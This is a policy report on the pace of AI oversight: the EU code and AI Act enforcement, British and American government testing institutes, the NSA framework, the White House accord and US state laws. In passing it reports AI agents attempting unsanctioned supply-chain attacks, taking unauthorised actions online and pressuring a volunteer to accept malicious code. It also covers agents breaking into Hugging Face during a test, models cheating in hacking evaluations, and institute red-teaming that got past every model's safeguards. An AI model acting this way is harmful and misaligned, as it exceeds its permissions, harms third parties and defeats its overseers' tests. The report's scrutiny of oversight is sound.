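The EU code covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Nearly a thousand participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote three drafts, with a round of comments after each. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties it supports took effect. Participants could comment, but the experts did not need their agreement, so no single group could hold up the text.

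Writing the code quickly left some matters open. One commitment in the code requires a developer to assign responsibility for managing severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October 2026, 15 months after the code, is entirely about how developers should interpret that commitment. This drawback is small, because developers had the code to follow in the meantime.

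The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published reports in 2025 on capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessments. Companies that run these tests can describe them sooner than a standards committee can. But the same companies decide what counts as good practice, and nobody has to follow it. The reports are most useful as a basis for a code or standard that others also help write.

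For frontier AI, the code is the best of these instruments so far because it was drafted quickly and has a legal duty behind it. A harmonised standard would give developers more certainty, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in June 2030.

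### Whether early standards lock in weak methods

Some people would accept this delay because a standard written too early can lock in a poor method. New York's hiring law, for example, requires audits of scoring tools to use a median test that can miss bias among the top candidates. A harmonised standard could make a weak test even harder to replace, because a company that passes gains legal protection and has little reason to look for a better test.

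But while a standard is delayed, vendors choose their own tests, so weak methods can still be used. A shared test at least lets researchers find a fault once and correct it for everyone, provided that the committee revises the test promptly. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw its citation of a faulty standard, but companies would then lack the presumption of conformity until a replacement is ready.

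Committees can reduce the risk that a standard becomes outdated by separating lasting duties from methods that change. The main standard could require a vendor to test for bias before every release, keep the data and explain its choice of measure. A shorter document could specify the current tests, and experts could replace it every year. This arrangement would fit poorly with the Commission's criteria, which favour reproducible tests and discourage arbitrary choices. A standard that required vendors only to choose a suitable measure would need little revision but would leave the regulator with little to check.

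The case for waiting is therefore strongest for numerical limits on accuracy and bias, where the wrong figure could protect harmful systems for years. It is weak for logging, human oversight and complaint handling, because companies in other industries have done these things for decades and a flawed first standard would be fairly easy to correct.

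## Government institutes that test AI models

A government can hire researchers, get access to a new model and test what it can do without waiting for a finished standard. Britain founded an institute to do this in November 2023, and the United States followed in 2024. Both rely on agreements with developers, while the EU's AI Office can also enforce a law.

### How a public institute works

An institute can download an open-weight model without permission, and it can test a released closed model as an ordinary customer unless the company closes its account. It needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release or with weaker safeguards. Testing with weaker safeguards matters because a commercial model may refuse hacking tasks it is able to do. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American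 centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The testers then run their evaluations and report what they found to the government and to the developer, so that the developer can fix problems. In the United States, experts from several agencies take part in some tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Britain's AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Institutes publish their findings last, if at all. If a result draws on a developer's confidential information, the institute can publish only what its agreement allows.

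The developer still decides whether to release the model. An institute that finds a serious danger can warn the company and ministers, but under a voluntary agreement it cannot order a delay.

Much of this work resembles what METR and Apollo do. AISI argues that state testers have an advantage because they can use the government's expertise and information on national security. A private evaluator may not know, for example, which kinds of attack a hostile state is preparing.

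### Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most outsiders therefore had to rely on the company's account of what it could do. AISI had access, and within two weeks it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

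The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI ran each model five times on the harder tasks and averaged the results. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error.

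The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack and gave it ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

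Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More importantly, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

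Anthropic soon gave AISI a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, an improvement that a government testing only at launch would have missed.

AISI also tracks the trend with a set of shorter tasks. It has timed human experts on over a third of them and estimated times for the rest, so it can work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. If that length doubles every d months, then

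growth in one year = 2^(12/d)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time of this capability at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. This raised the estimated growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but AISI could not measure by how much because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. The institute is now building harder simulations with active defenders.

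AISI's test of Mythos Preview added several things that a developer's own report could not. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, points out that AISI had run the same kinds of test since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with older models from different companies. AISI also had no product to sell, and its advice on basic security reached organisations without access to the model.

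A public tester can also find problems that a developer's tests miss. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permissions. In September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results may be right, because the tests put the model in different situations, but someone who saw only OpenAI's result might have thought the problem was solved.

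Governments face the same dangers as companies when they run these tests. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that in the worst case, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute has since changed its security and published an analysis of why the model behaved as it did.

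### How the British and American institutes compare

Britain built its team in less than a year. AISI says the responsible department had one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical staff. By comparison, the first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act took 41 months.

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered that "Super Intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISSI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department.

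| | Britain's AISI | America's CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | Over 30 technical staff by May 2024 | Recent departures; no permanent director |
| Tests | 22 unnamed models in one early count; several named models since | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publications | About 40 posts from February to October 2026 | Stopped publishing its reports in 2026 |
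| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement |

The budget figures come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), a November 2026 Associated Press investigation, which reports that CAISSI receives about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. METR raised seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months of 2026. ARC Prize spent about $359,000 running GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at a dozen settings. At that price, CAISSI's entire annual budget would pay for 28 such tests, with nothing left for salaries. Developers may supply some computing power free, but a centre this small will still struggle to test each new model thoroughly.

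CAISI has had good access to AI models. It reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Some of the models it had tested by then were still unreleased. The centre has published details of only a few of its tests, so it is hard to judge how thorough they were.

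AISI once disclosed almost as little. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted that AISI had tested 22 models, which it did not name, and had published only two detailed evaluations. In 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards, AISI recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and got past the safeguards of every model. Its 2026 publications are more useful to a company choosing a model, because several of them name the model tested and give scores.

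CAISI's published work included two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asks the White House to let the centre publish where possible. Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

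A few findings still reach the public through partners. In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment, which found that the model trailed the leading American closed models in hacking. The two institutes can therefore keep pace with deployment when they have access to a model, as they did here because they could download it.

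### CAISSI's ties to the White House

CAISSI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

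Critics worry that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also fear that officials might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Such changes would be hard to detect, because nobody outside government sees the original reports.

Others argue that a small office gains influence, and perhaps money, by working closely with the president's staff. Trump has taken a largely hands-off approach to AI safety, so a centre that the White House ignored could find serious problems without anyone acting on them. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support.

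The strongest argument for closer ties is that they could bring more money. The centre's $10 million is so little that even a modest increase would allow many more tests. The centre had also stopped publishing months before the new arrangement became public, so independence from the White House had not protected its publications. But extra funding would not answer the critics' main concern. If CAISI published its methods and scores, as AISI does, outsiders could at least notice when it went easy on an American company.

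### The secret testing framework and the NSA

While CAISI's future was uncertain, other agencies took the lead in testing models for hacking ability. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests. They were the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold.

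The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model is likely to exceed the threshold. They can also let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence.

A draft from May allowed 90 days for testing, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series were 56 days apart on average, so a 90-day test would often have lasted longer than the time between releases. A 30-day test would fit within that average gap. AISI published its first Mythos results less than 30 days after Anthropic's announcement, although it may have started work before then.

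The NSA can judge a model even if its developer declines to hand it over. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the agency may or may not tell the developer how it assessed the model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that companies cannot see or contest the benchmark used to assign the label. Without a developer's cooperation, though, the NSA would have difficulty testing a closed model before its release, when a warning is most useful.

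The agencies finished the AI framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials also gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how they would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The agencies worked very fast by government standards, but outsiders cannot tell whether the tests measure the right things.

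The White House's AI testing framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued federal agencies over it, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. In early November, however, the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

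Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because publishing them could help attackers, and developers might train their models on the answers. But these reasons do not apply to basic procedures, such as who sees the results or what happens when a model exceeds the threshold. AISI explains its methods and publishes scores without revealing its tasks.

The NSA is a natural choice to test models' hacking skills because it has some of the government's best cybersecurity specialists. It also wants to use the models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency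 that values a model's ability to attack may judge the risks of releasing it differently from one that only protects the public.

That double role could also discourage developers from taking part. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits the company placed on military uses of its models. Kosiba did not name any company that had provided an unreleased model, and it is unclear from his remarks whether the programme was fully operating.

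The programme's coverage is also narrow. Its tests concern hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make chemical weapons would not qualify. In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. The government can still test those after release, but by then it is too late to stop them spreading. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. The programme therefore excludes models that may become worryingly good at hacking within months of the ones it covers.

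Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defends a voluntary approach, saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours and would strangle innovation. He called for a flexible structure in which companies and government share information. The framework took 60 days to prepare, which supports his claim that informal arrangements can be quick. But a rule that only required developers to give testers access to their models would not become obsolete with each new model, because the testers could keep changing the tests.

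### NIST's other tests

NIST also has a testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that is separate from the classified one. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the programme would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, which they are less likely to have seen in training.

CAISSI has taken a similar approach to chemistry with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. They did not refuse more often when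 the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

DualChem gives the government a test that it chose and that developers have not trained on. But it arrived in October 2026, 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership. At the recent average of one new capability record every 53 days, AI models would set about 11 records in that time. Scale says it could easily repeat the work in other fields, and later tests may be quicker to develop now that the partners have a method.

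### What the international network has produced

Governments can save time by sharing tests. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. Their institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The assessment of Kimi K3 followed in 2026. AISI has also announced partnerships with France, Canada, Australia and Germany.

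A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works mainly on methods. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint international test of AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network published points of agreement and open questions about evaluation in February 2026, and met in Seoul that July to continue work on best practice.

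This work is valuable because results depend heavily on the test setup. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed even the apparent rate of progress. It also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can distort scores unless testers check the records. A small country can adopt solutions to these problems without working them out itself.

Sharing methods does not give every member access to the same models. A developer that lets AISI test an unreleased model has no duty to admit testers from Australia or Germany. Those testers can work on open-weight models straight away, but to test the most capable closed models, they need their own agreements with developers. Otherwise, they must rely on what the British and Americans are willing and able to share.

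## Laws, regulators and enforcement

An institute that tests models by agreement can warn a developer but cannot order it to do anything. Forcing a developer to act requires a law, an organisation to apply it and someone willing to bring the first case. These can arrive years apart, as with the EU AI Act.

### Three delays in the AI Act

| Stage | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Publication, 12 July 2024 | Almost 39 months |
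| Naming national authorities | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | Unfinished on 17 June 2026 | More than 22 months |
| Giving the AI Office its enforcement powers | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 24 months |
| First formal use of those powers | 2 August 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 22 days |

From the proposal to the first formal demand on a developer, the process took 64 months.

Passing the law took longest, but lawmakers used some of that time to improve it. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. If the EU had adopted the proposal within a year, the law would have had no rules for the models behind ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

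Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the EU AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for another year, a deliberate delay that gave them time to adjust. OpenAI released its GPT-5 series, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, within that year. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, but the Commission announced enforcement only from August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

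### National authorities

Most of the Act's rules on AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, depend on national governments. Each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which takes complaints, inspects systems already on sale and can impose penalties. It also needs a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. The deadline for naming both was 2 August 2025. A week beforehand most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*

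By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the appointments. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including France and Germany, had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

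Official figures were no better. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that in March only eight states had a national contact point on the European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The list still had eight in April, and three of those appointments awaited final adoption. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy and Lithuania appear as settled in both the official list and the nonprofit's count.

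The law firm CMS, however, says in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the member states did notify the Commission of their authorities. The two accounts may be compatible if most of the roughly 2,000 authorities are existing regulators of products such as toys, lifts or medical devices. Ireland alone has given the job to 15 existing bodies. They already know their industries, but each now needs someone who can examine an AI system.

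A named authority may also not be ready to work. Denmark's law naming its authorities took effect in August 2025, yet a year later the newspaper B.T. reported that the country had not appointed a national supervisor and that people had no way to complain (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)). Fewer than nine states therefore probably have working authorities.

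These gaps have little effect on a vendor of hiring software until the high-risk rules start, but they already affect an employee whose boss uses software to read emotions from faces, which the Act now bans at work. In June 2026, an Austrian employee in that position had no market surveillance authority to complain to. The Commission can take a government to court over such delays, but that procedure is slow too.

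### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, puts at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so for a developer with an annual turnover of T,

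maximum fine = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than New York's maximum of $1,500 a day for an unaudited hiring tool.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order would work for a closed model, but not for copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

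The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 in September. Based on the earlier estimate for embedded evaluators, continuous audits of twelve frontier developers would take at least 72 people, so the unit has to choose what to audit. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the unit's staff to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*).

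The office's responsibilities may grow faster than its staff. Under the Commission's Omnibus proposal, the office would also supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms, and systems whose provider made the underlying model. Niestadt reports that the Council wanted national authorities to keep some of these cases, such as those in law enforcement and finance. Centralising supervision would mean that 27 countries don't each need to hire the same scarce experts, but only if the office can hire enough of them.

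A small regulator depends heavily on tips. The AI Office has opened three channels: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on general-purpose models and one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful, because staff can know about problems that customers cannot see. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

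### The first demands on developers

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers before the office, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

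Some of the requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the office or published the required summary of their training data, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

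In November the European Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Its AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

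METR, a nonprofit, had published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August. It had OpenAI's cooperation and narrower questions, while the Commission has to build a case that could survive in court. Even so, the Commission, which has legal powers, was asking basic questions almost three months after METR had answered some of them.

The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over part of what happened. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the break-in took place during a test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, which favours OpenAI. But some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released four days before the last significant attack. If the exemption covers the research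 model, the EU's main AI law does not cover some of the risks that arise inside a developer, and hiring more staff for the office would not change that.

Critics want the Commission to move faster. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said its working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to verify. The complaint about verification is more serious, because a quick fine based on unverified documents might not survive an appeal, and the Commission gains little from requesting information if it cannot check the answers.

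### The White House accord

American developers face no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord instead. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
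- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all these reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so its wording applies more clearly than the AI Act's to a break-in during a test. But it has no penalties, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

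The companies had promised all this without dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. (It lists SpaceX in place of xAI.)

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for technical safety controls |
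| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, had the board committee meet to check compliance |

If the companies keep to these dates, each will have an auditor about three months after signing. No legislature discussed in this report has moved that fast. But the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators in November and may need little extra work to meet the auditor deadline. A company without one would have had four weeks to find an auditor in a field with very few qualified people, and a hurried appointment could meet the deadline but produce a weak audit.

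The internal layers may also be unreliable. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. An internal team only helps if managers act on its warnings. The board committee is supposed to make sure they do, but its members cannot fine the company, and outsiders may never see the reports it receives.

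Congress has not made the commitments compulsory. On the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory reviews. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The accord says its measures might eventually become law, but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

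House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change and "elusive" consensus had made the principles of a House task force on AI obsolete less than two years after the task force reported in December 2024. The Democrats' victory in both chambers in November 2026 may break the impasse in Congress, though the president can still veto what they pass.

### California, New York and the first state lawsuit

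States have moved faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act passed in September 2025, within a year of the governor's veto of a stricter bill, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

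New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws mainly require disclosure. A developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely decides what it contains. California's law does not require a developer to hire an outside auditor, so the voluntary accord is stricter on that point. The California law also defines an incident narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in that physically harmed nobody would have to qualify on some other ground, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk.

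California was the first government to sue a frontier developer over the Hugging Face break-in. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the last significant attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judgment could take years. When California sued, the Commission, which can impose larger fines, was still collecting answers.

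### Whether disclosure duties have made developers more open

The longest-running measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. A company scores one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover how the company builds a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (abilities, risks and safeguards) and what happens after release.

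| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each. Much of the rise therefore came from companies answering a request that no law required them to answer. In the third edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

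The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers replaced many indicators with more demanding ones and scored some companies for the first time. If ten companies averaged 58, adding four that scored 15 each would lower the average to about 46, even if no company had become more secretive. But the downward trend is consistent with Stanford's separate finding that leading developers have stopped publishing details such as dataset size and training time.

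None of the three editions is a fair test of the new laws. When the third appeared, the EU's disclosure duties had applied for only four months and carried no fines, and California's had not started. The index also counts only public information, so it would miss documents that a company gives to the AI Office in confidence. The safest conclusion is that voluntary openness did not last. An edition in 2027 could begin to show whether legal duties work better, particularly if the researchers rescore the same companies on the same indicators.

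### The case that existing law is enough

Laws on negligence, fraud, unfair business practices and discrimination rarely mention a technology, so they apply to an AI system from its first day of use. In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". An employer that rejects women unfairly, for example, breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program made the choice. One can reasonably argue from this that the law does not lag behind AI at all, and that a special AI statute mostly adds rules that will soon be out of date.

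Newer general laws can work in the same way. The EU has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which it proposed before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI therefore has to assess the service's systemic risks. But as Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface points out, the act does not regulate how a developer builds or trains a model.

A pending case over the Hugging Face break-in tests the argument. By the end of September 2026, less than twelve weeks after the last significant attack, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow had filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball reports that they rely on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which dates from the 1980s. They could sue without a new law, as defenders of existing law would predict.

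Winning may be harder, because most offences under that statute require someone to have acted knowingly, and no OpenAI employee seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents identified the attack as outside their tasks, but a court would have to decide whether a program can know something in the legal sense and whether its knowledge counts as the company's. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they lose on this point, the statute will not cover the conduct, even though it was in force from the first day.

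Proving a case is also difficult because the best evidence is in OpenAI's records. METR's investigators could not read them all without AI agents, even with the company's help, and their report does not cover OpenAI's safeguards, which are central to California's suit. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more records, but a small nonprofit then has to pay experts to interpret them, and OpenAI can afford many more experts. California's attorney general has more staff than a small nonprofit and can investigate before trial, so the state has a better chance of proving its case.

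The threat of lawsuits can change a developer's behaviour before any victim wins in court. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Developers have more reason to spend on safety when victims are more likely to prove their case. Suppose a $5 million precaution removes a 10% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of damage. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if victims could prove their claims only 30% of the time, the precaution would save the developer just $3 million in expected damages, and the developer might skip it. When the law is also unpredictable, the developer cannot tell which precautions would protect it in court.

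Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that someone had attacked it, a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. A single rejection also doesn't show how the tool treats women in general. To show a pattern, the applicant needs selection rates, which the employer or vendor holds. The European Commission defends the AI Act partly by arguing that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated them unfairly. New York's audit law was supposed to supply selection rates, but employers rarely published them and the city had too few staff to check.

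Existing law therefore solves part of the pacing problem. It works best when the damage is visible, the victim can afford to sue and money can repair the harm. It works badly for small harms spread over many people who do not notice them, and for accidents so large that no company could pay for them. Disclosure rules and audits can help with the small harms by producing evidence for the courts. A judgment comes too late for the largest accidents, so the model has to be checked before the developer uses or releases it.

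## Proposals to speed institutions up

Checking a model before its developer uses or releases it takes expertise, staff and legal authority, and most governments are short of all three. Many proposals for speeding up oversight would have the government set the goals and leave the technical work to private organisations that can do it faster. Other proposals are to change how governments update their rules, or to fund more staff and computing power.

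### Regulatory markets

A legislature can require hiring software to be fair, but it rarely has the expertise to design a test for fairness. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes giving this job to licensed private regulators.

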